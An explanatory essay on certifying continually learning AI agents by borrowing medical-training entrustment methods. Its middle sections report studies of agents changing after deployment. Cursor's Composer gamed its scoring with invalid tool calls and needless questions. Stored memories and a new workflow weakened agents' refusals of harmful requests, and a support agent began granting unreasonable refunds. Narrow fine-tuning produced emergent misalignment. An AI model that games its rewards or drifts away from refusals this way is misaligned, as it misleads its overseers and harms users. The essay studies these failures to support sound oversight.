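# Certifying AI systems that keep learning on the job with methods from medical training

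## How medicine decides when a trainee may act alone

Trainee physicians learn much of their work by treating real patients, and more experienced physicians relax their supervision as the trainees improve. Medical educators call the decision to relax supervision entrustment. Someone lets a trainee do a defined task at a stated level of supervision and accepts the remaining risk. Much of the large literature on this decision starts from a 2005 proposal by the Dutch education researcher Olle ten Cate. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, raise a similar problem. Someone has to decide which tasks to give an agent, how much to check its work, and what evidence to base those decisions on. The agent may also keep changing after it starts work.

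### From medical school to unsupervised practice

A new graduate of a US medical school may not yet practise alone. She first spends three to seven years as a resident, treating patients in a hospital or clinic while she trains in a specialty such as paediatrics or surgery. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME, 2026) sets the rules for these programmes in its *Common Program Requirements* and calls "graded authority and responsibility for patient care" a core tenet of the training.

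The supervisor is closest to the resident's work and is usually an attending physician, who has finished training and has the hospital's permission to treat patients independently. The attending remains responsible for the patient even when the resident does all of the work. The training programme's director and faculty decide how much independence each resident gets, and the director makes the final evaluation when the resident leaves.

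A licensing board, which in the United States is a state body, grants legal permission to practise. According to ten Cate's *A primer on entrustable professional activities*, most Western countries began to regulate the profession nationally in the nineteenth century to protect citizens from incompetent practitioners. Boards commonly require a period of supervised work first. In Australia, for example, graduates must complete a year of practice under close supervision before the Medical Board of Australia grants them general registration (Kwan, Crampton and colleagues, 2016, *Bridging the gap*). Specialty boards issue a separate certificate, which residents earn by examination after training.

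A licence is broad, and hospitals narrow it by granting privileges, which are permissions to do particular kinds of work there. A surgeon may hold privileges for gallbladder operations but not for heart surgery. People disagree about how narrow privileges should be, especially when a new technology arrives. *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* (ten Cate and Taylor, 2021) gives the example of robotic surgery, where surgeons argued over whether a colleague trained on the robot should receive a wide certificate or one for specific operations only. In the end, surgeons who had taken voluntary courses or had operated with another surgeon's guidance could use the robot at their own discretion.

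### One resident, one task

A resident in her first weeks in an emergency department may have to assess adults who arrive with acute chest pain, which has some harmless causes and some that can kill within hours. Kwan and colleagues worked with 12 supervising doctors from a large Sydney hospital to define what this task involves. The resident must take a history and examine the patient quickly, choose and interpret tests, form a working diagnosis and begin treatment. She must also recognise a critically ill patient and call for help with the right urgency.

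A resident learning to assess chest pain first watches a supervisor do it, then does it herself with the supervisor beside her. ACGME requires first-year residents to begin under this direct supervision, with the supervising physician physically present for the key portions of the encounter. After some weeks or months, the resident moves to indirect supervision, in which the supervisor leaves the room and neither watches nor listens, but is immediately available to give advice or come back and take part. Later still, under what ACGME calls oversight, the supervisor reviews the case and gives feedback after the patient has received care. By the end of residency, the resident may be directly supervising a newcomer's first chest pain assessment.

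A resident's progress differs from task to task. She may assess chest pain with the supervisor down the corridor but still need someone next to her for a lumbar puncture in a child. ACGME also tells programmes to match supervision to the complexity and acuity of the case, as well as to the resident's training and ability, so a supervisor who stayed away for a stable patient may return for a sicker one an hour later. The resident must know the limits of her authority, and the programme must set guidelines for when she has to contact her supervisor.

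### Why lists of competencies were not enough

For centuries doctors learned on the job as apprentices, with little formal assessment. *Bringing competencies closer to day-to-day clinical work through entrustable professional activities* (ten Cate, Tobin and Stokes, 2017) describes the decades of reform that followed, when training institutions and regulators in several countries set out to redefine the competent doctor. They wrote frameworks of competencies, the knowledge, skills and attitudes that a doctor should have. The ACGME framework had six headings, including patient care, interpersonal skills and systems-based practice. The reformers wanted every graduate to meet a minimum standard, whereas older programmes had relied largely on time served.

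Supervisors found the competency frameworks hard to use. They could score a resident on professionalism or communication and still not know whether to let the resident work alone. In *Entrustment as Assessment*, ten Cate (2016) observes that such scores often do not translate into a judgement that the trainee can work effectively unsupervised. According to Kwan and colleagues, assessors also tended to reduce the competencies behind a complex task to simple and potentially trivial behaviours, because those were easier to assess. A licence has the opposite problem, because it should guarantee readiness for unsupervised practice but covers more work than any educator can oversee.

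In 2005 ten Cate proposed assessing something in between, the entrustable professional activity (EPA), which is a unit of professional work that a programme can hand over to a trainee once she has shown the competence to do it unsupervised. "Managing patients with cataract" is an EPA, but presenting a paper in a classroom is not, because it contributes nothing to anyone's care. As a rough test, ten Cate and Taylor suggest that the result should be something that "does not have to be checked again". A student nurse who takes a patient's temperature and enters it in the record, with nobody double-checking, therefore performs a very small EPA. A medical student who ranks the possible diagnoses does not perform one if a supervisor reviews the ranking every time before anyone acts on it. She gets good practice, but nobody is relying on her yet.

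An assessor using EPAs asks whether the trainee can do an activity without supervision and, if not, which competencies she lacks. A resident who cannot yet perform a lumbar puncture on a child alone might need better technical skill or better communication with the family. The idea spread quickly. Ten Cate and Taylor counted more than 450 journal articles since 2007 with "entrustable" in the title or abstract, and nursing, dentistry and veterinary medicine also adopted it. The term also became less precise, as some programmes applied it to personal qualities or to exercises that no patient depended on.

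### Competence and permission

The blurring matters because competence and entrustment belong to different people. A resident has competence, but an entrustable professional activity (EPA) describes work, like a line in a job description, and ten Cate and Taylor point out that nobody can possess one. A programme that lists gallbladder removal as a competency does not specify which abilities the surgeon needs, which may include discussing the choice with a patient as well as manual skill.

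Entrustment is something others grant to a trainee. *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision* (ten Cate and Chen, 2020) explains that it stems from a judgement of the trainee's competence and adds permission to act with more responsibility and less supervision. *Entrustment as Assessment* (ten Cate) describes it as recognising an ability, a right and a duty to act. The duty means that once a programme has entrusted a resident with managing chest pain, colleagues will expect her to do it. *Validity theory applied to entrustment as an approach to assessment* (Touchie, ten Cate and colleagues, 2024) accordingly describes a shift in what assessors measure, from the capability to provide competent care to readiness for responsibility. Two residents of equal skill can hold different permissions without either permission being a measurement error.

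A supervisor who lets a trainee act alone takes a risk. *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education* (Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the organisational psychologist Roger Mayer's definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whom one cannot monitor or control. A supervisor who has left the room will not see a clinical sign that the resident misses, but is still responsible if the patient is harmed.

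Gin and colleagues argue that accepting risk is not enough for trust. An investor can buy shares in a company he distrusts because he likes the odds. He may even assess its ability and integrity first. On their account, he does not need to believe that the company is benevolent, whereas a supervisor has to believe that the trainee will approach the task with the patient's interest at heart. This distinction matters in practice because a record of past cases gives odds for similar cases, but a supervisor who leaves a resident in charge overnight is also relying on how she will behave in a case the record does not cover.

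Ten Cate and Chen group the qualities relevant to trusting a trainee under agency, reliability, integrity, capability and humility. A humble trainee, in their sense, knows her limits, asks for help and learns from mistakes. Gin and colleagues treat humility as the quality that most distinguishes trust in a trainee from trust in general, because a supervisor outside the room can usually step in only if the resident calls. So a moderately skilled resident who calls early may be safer to leave alone than a more skilled one who does not.

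### Decisions on the spot

Most entrustment is ad hoc, meaning that a supervisor decides on the spot, without a meeting or a form, to let a trainee do a task for one patient. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* (Holzhausen, Maaz and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a senior medical student who is about to take a history from a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervisor can sit in, or wait outside and judge the student's performance from her report. In a second version, the patient is a 49-year-old man who also has chest pain. Many supervisors would now want to be in the room, even though the student's knowledge is the same.

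Holzhausen and colleagues explain the difference with a model in two steps. The supervisor first forms an intention to entrust, and this depends on three of the five groups of factors that researchers have identified:

- the trainee, whose ability, benevolence and integrity the supervisor estimates;
- the supervisor, since some people trust more readily than others and some remember a case that went badly;
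- the relationship, because a supervisor who has just met a trainee has only credentials and a first impression to go on.

The supervisor then weighs that intention against the perceived risk, which depends mostly on the task (how complex and urgent it is) and the context (the time of day, who else is available to help). If the risk looks greater than the trust, the supervisor stays. The outcome informs the next decision about the same trainee.

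Because the two steps are separate, what a supervisor permits does not reliably show what the supervisor believes. A supervisor may give an urgent task to an inexperienced trainee because nobody else is available, or hold back an experienced one after earlier decisions that ended badly. A count of how often a resident worked alone therefore reflects staffing as well as judgements of her readiness. The model combines organisational psychology, research on military command teams and studies of supervising physicians. Its developers did not settle how much each factor matters and called for experiments to find out.

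### The committee's decision

Summative entrustment is meant to remove as much of that noise as possible. It is a formal decision, based on many observations, that a trainee may do a task at a given supervision level from now on. In ten Cate and Taylor's example, a supervisor says, "from now on you may always see these patients on your own". Because the decision works as a credential and covers future patients, they want it to draw on several sources of information.

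There is no general rule for how many observations are enough. At the medical school in Utrecht, most of the smaller EPAs in students' clinical placements require two brief observations and two discussions, all recent and satisfactory. In the discussions, a supervisor asks what the student knows about the activity and its risks, and what she would do in an unusual case. Activities with higher stakes require more observations. Trainees learning colonoscopy, the inspection of the bowel with a flexible camera, were customarily allowed to act alone after 140 supervised procedures. In a study cited by ten Cate and Taylor, it took 500 procedures before every trainee reached a 90 percent success rate.

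In the United States, the judgement falls to a clinical competency committee, which reviews the assessments of every resident in a programme. ACGME made these committees compulsory in the accreditation system it launched in 2013, according to *The Purpose, Structure, and Process of Clinical Competency Committees*. The members read each resident's file, which contains supervisors' observations, examination results and comments from colleagues. They discuss the resident and compare her performance with the Milestones, which describe successive stages of competence in each specialty. They then make a recommendation to the programme director, who decides. Where a programme uses EPAs, the committee can also judge which supervision level she is ready for. ACGME (2015) stressed in its guidebook for the committees that professional self-regulation depends heavily on the committees' judgement.

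The case for a committee is that a group can correct one supervisor's blind spots. *The Science of Effective Group Process* lists members who are too alike, poor data, unshared information and groupthink as things that can spoil this advantage. Ten Cate and Taylor also warn against committees simply adding up the required assessments, which they call a "calculation of competence". They want experts to decide whether the evidence is sufficient, using the numbers as a guide.

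*Investigating the Roles and Impact of Clinical Competency Committees* (Ekpenyong, Holmboe and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 84 studies of how these committees work. In one study, most programmes concentrated on finding residents in difficulty and gave less attention to developing the others. Members of a Canadian committee found their formal assessment data lacking and considered anecdotes, hearsay and personal impressions invaluable. Such informal evidence may be worth using, since a colleague's unease can carry information that no form records, but an outsider cannot audit it and the resident cannot easily contest it. The case for committees rests more on reasoning about groups than on evidence that patients fare better, because few of the 84 studies looked at outcomes. The reviewers called for systematic research on whether the committees improve training or patient care.

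In a study of several paediatric programmes included in the review, committees judged whether residents were ready for unsupervised practice in 17 EPAs. By graduation, 90 percent of residents had reached that level in only 8 of them. Residents nonetheless finish on a schedule, and the legal system still mostly gives them permission for all activities at once. Their licence and specialty certificate do not list the activities in which a committee still had doubts. A summative decision about a single EPA may also have no legal force. *Entrustment as Assessment* argues that for such a decision to count, regulators, insurers and patients would have to accept that a physician still in training can bear full responsibility for specific tasks.

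### An assumption about change

The committee assumes that a resident it discusses in spring will be much the same when she treats patients in summer, perhaps a little better. For people, this assumption is reasonable. Ekpenyong and colleagues studied ten years of data from an internal medicine programme and found that many residents' entrustment scores stayed close to a statistical model's predictions. When a resident's scores departed from these predictions, the committee had a chance to step in early.

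Skills fade without practice, so ten Cate and Taylor recommend that each EPA carry an expiry date for doctors who stop doing the work. They have a timescale of years in mind, and compare a new graduate to a new car that the seller guarantees for some number of years or miles. They cite surgical programme directors who noticed a marked loss of skill in residents who had been away on research, usually for one to three years.

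An AI agent can change faster than that. Its operator can replace the underlying model or rewrite its instructions in an evening. The new version may do the task better than the one reviewers approved, or worse, or it may handle most cases better but ask for help less often when it should. A committee could gather every observation that ten Cate and Taylor ask for and still have assessed a version that is no longer in use. It is therefore unclear how far a summative decision about such an agent can be relied on.

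## How an AI agent changes after it is put to work

Replacing the model is only one way an AI agent can change after its operator puts it to work. An agent consists of a language model and the software that lets the model act. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The operator then adds written instructions, a memory of earlier work, tools such as a prescription database, and permissions to use them. Together these parts form the agent's configuration, which is everything that determines its behaviour at a given moment.

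*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's configuration as θ = (M, mem, T, W), where M is the model, mem the memory, T the tools and W the workflow, the sequence of steps the agent follows. When the agent finishes a task, it has a record of its actions, τ, and some feedback, r, such as a customer's rating. An update rule, f, combines these with the current configuration to produce the next one, θ′ = f(θ, τ, r). Designers choose f to raise performance on the agent's tasks. Behaviour that the feedback does not measure may improve or get worse.

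### Retraining on data from use

Most deployed language models learn nothing while they serve users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which a developer trains a model, freezes its weights, evaluates it and releases it. Users then work with that version until the next release. According to Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, operators tend to patch the instructions after a mistake, and the same kind of mistake eventually comes back.

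In January 2026 the Oxford initiative thought continual learning at scale was still some way off for the most advanced models. By March, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, the code-editor company Cursor had described a way to retrain its coding model, Composer, on user data and release a new version as often as every five hours.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Cursor updates its Composer model with reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a model's weights so that highly scored behaviour becomes more likely. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of words) from sessions with the current version and converts users' reactions into scores. It then calculates new weights, tests whether anything has got significantly worse, and releases the new version if the results are good. When Cursor compared versions on live users,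 the new one did slightly better. Its edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

The weights stay fixed between releases, so an assessor could examine each version. At the fastest pace, however, the assessor would have five hours before the next version arrived, and more than thirty could arrive in a week. Cursor's engineers know about each release, but a programmer who uses Composer may see only an unchanged product name.

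Twice, this training taught Composer to avoid bad scores without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model sent an invalid command to a tool, so Composer began to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty. It also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the scoring did not penalize it for code it had not written. The engineers noticed the second problem because they were monitoring how often the model edited code, and they changed the scoring. A supervisor who took the questions as a sign of humility would have misread them, because Composer had learned to ask them as a way to avoid a penalty.

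Other operators can now buy similar tools. Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*, reports that Microsoft's agent-building platform, Foundry, gained tools in November for reinforcement learning on a customer's own data. The customer's experts can also rate and comment on records of the agent's work, a feature still in preview. Each accepted improvement becomes the baseline for the next comparison, which is a sensible way to measure progress but can miss a slow decline. If a team tolerates a one-point loss on a safety test in every round, the score can fall ten points over ten rounds without any single comparison looking alarming.

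Updating a model continuously while people use it is still closer to research than to routine practice. *Interactive Training* (2025) describes a demonstration with NeuralOS, a model that imitates a computer's operating system by predicting the next screen. The researchers gathered 746 sequences of real use over 14 days and kept uploading new weights to the public version during retraining.

An operator that has kept a model's old weights can restore them, but the model then loses everything it has learned since. Removing a single harmful pattern from the weights is much harder. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, nobody knows how to do this reliably, although an operator can delete a harmful document from a memory.

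### Memory, skills and tools

Memory can change an agent's behaviour while the model's weights stay the same. Before each task, software retrieves relevant notes from earlier work and places them in the model's prompt, so a new note can change the response. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write this as y = π_θ([x; M(x)]), where x is the new task, M(x) is the set of retrieved notes, π_θ is the unchanged model and y is its response.

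This kind of change is already common in products. In April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a background process called dreaming, which compiles memories from a user's past chats. A newer version, released in June 2026, also revises old memories as time passes. Gangwar (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that paying users in the United States would get it first, and free users in the following weeks. According to Thurrott, users can review and manage a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about them. Two people who use ChatGPT on the same day are therefore using different configurations.

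Agents for businesses can pool their memories. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a process, also called dreaming, that reads the records of past sessions, looks for patterns across several agents and rewrites their memory. Anthropic offered it in May as a research preview, an early release to developers who request access. The developer chooses whether a person reviews the changes first or the process updates the memory automatically. Under the automatic setting, a change may affect the agents' work without anyone having read it.

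Anthropic reports that with dreaming, agents at the legal technology company Harvey completed about six times as many tasks in the company's tests. This is evidence of capability, and *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against treating such evidence as evidence of safety. A test after an update supports a safety claim only if it also measures behaviour that matters for safety.

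Agents also work from written procedures, often called skills. LangChain's *Continual learning for AI agents* separates an agent into the model, the harness (the program that runs the model) and the context, which holds instructions and skills. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the context includes a file of standing instructions and a folder of skills. The agent OpenClaw can use skills from a shared collection. A change to an instruction or skill file takes effect the next time the agent reads it. Anyone with access can read the file and restore an earlier copy. An agent with permission to edit files may be able to rewrite its own instructions.

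Researchers are now training models specifically to write skills. In *CODESKILL* (2026), a model learned to extract skills from records of programming work, revise them and maintain the collection. It trained for 500 steps on 660 tasks. The model that wrote the code stayed frozen, so an assessor who examined only that model would have found no change.

Tools add another risk, because a tool that is safe for one job may be dangerous in the next. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an archive of files and could write and save a small program to do it. It then had to unpack a second archive, which might contain a file path designed to reach outside the intended folder. On average across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5 percent of the second tasks. Sometimes the saved tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent used a sound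 tool without the necessary checks. This figure does not show whether the agents would have done better without a saved tool.

Agents were even less careful with tools from elsewhere. The same researchers made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of popular public software, then asked six models to turn them into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.28 percent of the time. Adding one sentence that told it to assess safety first raised its refusal rate to 69 percent, but almost a third of the malicious samples still got through. An operator can delete a bad tool but cannot recover data that the tool has already sent to a stranger. In most products, people still choose the tools, and agents that build their own collections are found mainly in research.

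### A new model from the vendor, or new cases

Many operators rent their model from a vendor. When the vendor replaces it, every behaviour of the agent can change at once, even if the operator has not changed the instructions, memory or tools. The operator may learn of the replacement if the vendor announces it, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that there is little transparency about how often vendors update their models. An operator can go back to the old model only while the vendor still offers it.

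Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Microsoft released Decision-1 in October 2026 and Decision-1.1 in November. According to Dotson, the new version runs on a different base model, Google's Gemma 4, and can also analyse images.

An agent's performance can also change when nobody has altered the agent, because the cases it receives have changed. An agent that renews prescriptions might begin to receive older patients who each take more medicines, perhaps because a nearby clinic has closed. This happens to deployed systems of every kind, as quickly or slowly as the cases change. The operator gets no release note about the change and cannot reverse it, but can send the unfamiliar cases to a person.

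Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied this problem in factories run by the German engineering company Bosch, which used models to predict when machines would need maintenance. Over five years, 25 product variants entered production. The models had to learn about each new variant without getting worse at the older ones still being made, a loss that machine-learning researchers call forgetting. Methods designed to prevent forgetting reduced cost-related measures by more than 40 percent compared with alternatives such as ordinary retraining. A maintenance model is much simpler than a clinical agent, but a clinic would face a similar dilemma. An agent left alone may do badly on new kinds of patients, but retraining may make it worse with earlier kinds.

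### Losing caution through harmless experience

So far, most of these changes concern what an agent can do. Supervisors also rely on a trainee's dispositions, meaning how she tends to act, including whether she stops when she should. In several experiments, agents' dispositions changed while they were learning to do their jobs better. Shao and colleagues call such unintended changes misevolution.

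Zhao and colleagues tested whether harmless work could make an agent less safe. Their agents, based on seven models, completed ordinary tasks on websites or in a simulated household and stored lessons from them. The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests and measured the attack success rate, the share of requests on which an agent behaved unsafely. The models' weights never changed. When the agents used a memory fixed in advance, the rate rose for every model on all three sets of tests. It rose by 6 to 14 percentage points on BrowserART, a test for agents that use a web browser, and by about 2 to 7 points on Agent-SafetyBench.

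Longer prompts can make a model behave worse whatever they contain, so the researchers added a control. They removed the lessons and expanded the instructions to keep the prompt the same length. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for agents that kept adding to their memory as they worked.

| Model | Web: before | Web: with lessons | Web: longer instructions only | Household: before | Household: with lessons | Household: longer instructions only |
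|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 64.0 | 49.0 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 79.0 | 68.0 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

Longer instructions alone changed the rates by no more than about three points, so the content of the lessons explains most of the rise. Retrieving more lessons for each task made the agents even less safe, and none of the models returned to its original level in runs of about 800 steps.

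The lessons came from tasks that the agents were right to complete, so the lessons described how to get things done and gave no examples of stopping. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which a lesson had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Many involved a routine that was harmless in its original setting, such as lighting something in a kitchen. In other cases, the lesson had only taught the agent to format its output correctly. Before the lesson, the agent had failed to carry out the harmful request because its output was malformed. These formatting cases made up 18 to 39 percent of the household failures, depending on the model. In them the agent became more capable, which suggests that its earlier safety record was partly luck.

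Thousands of routine renewals could give a prescribing agent the same bias towards action, making it slower to refer an unusual patient to a doctor. This is an extrapolation from results on websites and in simulated kitchens, but an operator could test for the bias by including patients the agent should refer.

To counter this, Zhao and colleagues also stored lessons from 50 harmful tasks. When these included examples of refusal, the attack success rate rose much less, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks. A clinic could face the same trade-off if its agent referred so many patients to a doctor that it saved no work.

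Shao and colleagues found a larger effect in a coding agent that worked through a set of real software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. With these strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4 percent of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4 percent, and produced working malicious code in 20.6 percent of cases, up from 0.6 percent. In the remaining quarter of cases it neither refused nor succeeded, so attempts increased more than successes did. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, refusals recovered to only 66.9 percent.

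In another experiment, a simulated customer service agent went through 100 rounds of conversation, with a test every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, when its performance collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with satisfied customers. Each test used only ten questions, so the timing of the collapse is more informative than the exact scores. An assessor who approved the agent at round 50 would have seen no warning in the results up to then.

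The researchers also wrote 40 sets of memories by hand, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one medical case, past success with reassurance led an agent to recommend deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Across seven models, the agents put what had worked before ahead of the user's or the business's interests in 71.8 percent of cases on average, and never did so without the memories. Telling the agents to treat memories as references reduced the figure to 51.4 percent. Because the researchers chose misleading memories, the result shows that agents can follow a bad lesson but provides little evidence of how often they would form one.

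A change in workflow can have similar effects and look harmless to a reviewer. Shao and colleagues used a program to search for the best way to organise an agent's work on coding problems. The program selected a workflow that produces three answers and combines them into one, which is a common and sensible technique. The agent then refused only 5.6 percent of malicious requests, down from 36.3 percent. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a malicious request was often the most harmful. Adding an instruction to consider safety only reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 83.1 to 77.5 percent.

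Safety declined more slowly when models were retrained. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Shao and colleagues ran it for 200 steps, and safety fell gradually even though none of the problems was explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent. Some of these models had never had the usual training to act as assistants, which makes them a poor guide to finished products. But safety also fell in a system based on a Llama model that had received such training. A third system, which learned to operate a computer, no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing websites.

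Changes in memory are at least easier to reverse. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), removing the memory altogether made unsafe responses much less common, though doing so also removes anything useful the agent has learned. The experiments by Zhao and Shao and their colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effects may differ in products from late 2026. But the direction was consistent across several developers' models, and Composer shows that training on real use can teach unwanted habits to a commercial product too.

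### Narrow training with broad effects

Composer's bad habits concerned the work it was training on, but narrow training can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts the first demonstration, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

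Later studies produced emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave more broadly, in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. They trained the models on risky financial advice, recommendations of extreme sports or bad medical advice. Even a rank-1 adapter, about the simplest add-on that fine-tuning can attach to a model's weights, was enough to cause it. The medical result is the most relevant to a hospital that wants to fine-tune a model on its own records. But the training data in these studies were deliberately bad, and ordinary records with occasional errors may not have the same effect.

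*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a Llama model gave misaligned answers 40.7 percent of the time after training on risky financial data, compared with none before. Its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. The researchers then tried to repair the model by steering, which means adjusting its internal activity while it produces an answer. One method raised its honesty score to 79.4 percent, but 24.2 percent of its answers were still misaligned. An assessor who tested only honesty would have concluded that the repaired model was better than the original.

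Steering can also make a model broadly misaligned, as the title of *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* indicates. The paper mentions that Soligo and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent broad misalignment during fine-tuning by penalising the model for departing too far from its original responses. An operator that wants the model to learn something new has to decide how far to let those responses change.

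Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the same narrow training affected a model's answers to some questions much more than others. None of the training schedules they tried taught the narrow task equally well while leaving the model clearly better aligned, but the model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped to predict which questions it would give misaligned answers to afterwards. Developers might eventually use such signals to choose what to test after an update. For now, a good result on a few questions gives limited assurance about the rest.

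### What a certificate would have to name

A language model that is retrained on new tasks tends to get worse at old ones, which LangChain describes as a central challenge of retraining. This happens without warning, so the operator finds out only by testing the old tasks again. Teachers in a residency programme, by contrast, do not expect a resident to forget how to assess chest pain while she is learning lumbar punctures.

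Residents pick up bad habits from praise. One who is complimented on her speed may start to call her supervisor less often. Her habit affects her own patients, and the nurses and doctors who work with her can notice it. A habit in a model's weights can reach everyone who uses the model as soon as the vendor releases the new version. A habit stored in memory may reach fewer people. What ChatGPT remembers about one user should affect only that user, but Anthropic's "dreaming" feature can carry a lesson from one agent to a whole team.

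Operators also have an advantage over residency programmes. They can restore last week's version of an agent, or run the old and new versions on the same cases before anyone relies on the new one, but only if they have saved every part of the agent and know exactly which parts made up the old version.

For the same reason, a certificate for "Composer" or "ChatGPT" would not identify what the assessors had tested. It would have to name a configuration. Anthropic's platform for business agents already comes close to this. *Claude Managed Agents*, a guide to the platform, describes an agent as a combination of model, instructions, tools, connections to other software and skills, which a developer defines once and then reuses under an identifier. Memory is not on that list, although the experiments on misevolution show that memory alone can make an agent less safe. A usable certificate would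 need to record at least:

- the exact version of the model's weights;
- the instructions, skills and workflow, word for word;
- the tools and their versions, with the agent's permissions to use them;
- the contents of the memory on the day of the assessment.

A certificate would have to specify which cases it covers, since a configuration that performs well for one group of patients may perform badly for another.

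If an agent rewrites its memory after every session, its certificate could be out of date by the next morning. The operator could freeze the memory, or have a person approve each change, which Anthropic's platform allows. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests separating the parts that keep an agent safe from those that learn, and limiting how much the agent may change from its assessed state. Memory would be hard to separate this way, because the harmful lessons in Zhao and colleagues' experiments were ordinary notes about finishing ordinary tasks.

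A hospital can keep copies of its agent's instructions, tools and memory and compare them with what the assessors saw. It usually cannot do the same for the weights of a model that runs on a vendor's computers, so it has to trust the vendor that the same version name still refers to the same model.

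## Defining the task and the level of supervision

A certificate for an AI agent would have to name a configuration, define the work the agent may do, and state how closely someone must oversee it. Medical educators define the work and the supervision for each entrustable professional activity (EPA), because people can disagree about what a title alone covers. A resident permitted to manage patients with cataract, for example, might reasonably wonder whether she may also operate on them. In *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity*, ten Cate and Taylor therefore recommend that programmes write an eight-part description.

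### The eight parts of a description

The task's title should read like an item in a job description. Ten Cate and Taylor prefer "Assessing patients using echocardiography" to "Assess a patient using echocardiography", because the plural shows that the permission covers future patients too. They also object to "Give or receive a patient handover", because it is unclear whether a trainee has permission to give handovers, receive them, or both.

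The second part sets out what the activity includes and excludes. A trainee must have mastered everything included, even elements that many patients will not need. The activity must also be a whole piece of work that one person could do alone, so a programme should not certify a step that trainees only ever perform as part of something larger.

The next part is a list of what could go wrong, which for cataract surgery includes a tear in the capsule behind the lens, a detached retina, anxiety and unnecessary expense. Ten Cate and Taylor added this part because assessors often think only about the consequences for the trainee. Assessors tend to promote a struggling trainee when the evidence against her is thin, and a written list of harms reminds them of her future patients.

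The fourth part links the activity to the most relevant headings in the programme's competency framework. For example, communication is necessary for requesting organ donation but only useful for drawing up a management plan. The fifth part lists the knowledge, skills, attitudes and experience that a trainee needs before anyone relaxes supervision. It may refer to a textbook or an examination, or require a minimum number of procedures, although reaching that number does not show that the trainee is skilled.

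The sixth part specifies the evidence needed for a summative decision. The amount needed depends on how varied the patients are, how consistently the trainee performs and how much supervision will remain. The evidence may also need to come from several kinds of observer, since a nurse or a patient may notice things that a physician does not.

The last two parts give the supervision level that the programme expects at each stage of training and how long permission lasts without practice. A doctor whose permission has lapsed can give up the activity or work under supervision until colleagues trust her again. The programme can set the time limit but cannot enforce it.

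### Five levels of supervision

The usual medical scale numbers the stages of a resident's progress towards independence:

1. The trainee may watch but not perform the activity.
2. She may perform it with a supervisor in the room.
3. She may perform it with the supervisor outside the room but quickly available.
4. She may work unsupervised, with at most distant oversight.
5. She may supervise more junior trainees.

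Ten Cate and Taylor illustrate the scale with the four-year record of a trainee called Jones. Early in the third year, Jones supervises juniors in one activity but still needs a supervisor in the room for another. A programme can compare such a record with its expected timetable and adjust the training. Ten Cate and Taylor also want trainees to ask for promotion when they feel ready.

Assessors who use the scale have to make a forecast. On an ordinary assessment form they record how well the trainee did, but on the kind ten Cate and Taylor recommend, they judge whether she is "ready for supervision at level x". However, *Assessing Trainees and Making Entrustment Decisions* (2020), by ten Cate, Schwartz and Chen, warns that some scales for measuring entrustment are only weakly related to the decisions they should support.

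### What supervisors weigh besides skill

To find out what reassures supervisors enough to leave the room, ten Cate and Chen analysed ten studies, published between 2008 and 2018, of the qualities that supervisors look for in trainees. The studies' lists ranged from three qualities to 24, and different studies often used different words for the same thing. Ten Cate and Chen grouped them under five headings:

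- capability, which means doing the task in varied circumstances and in reasonable time, with an awareness of what could go wrong;
- reliability, which covers careful, predictable work and doing what one has promised;
- integrity, which includes admitting errors and putting the patient's interests first;
- humility, which includes accepting correction as well as asking for help;
- agency, which means anticipating problems, proposing a plan and reporting an omission before anyone asks.

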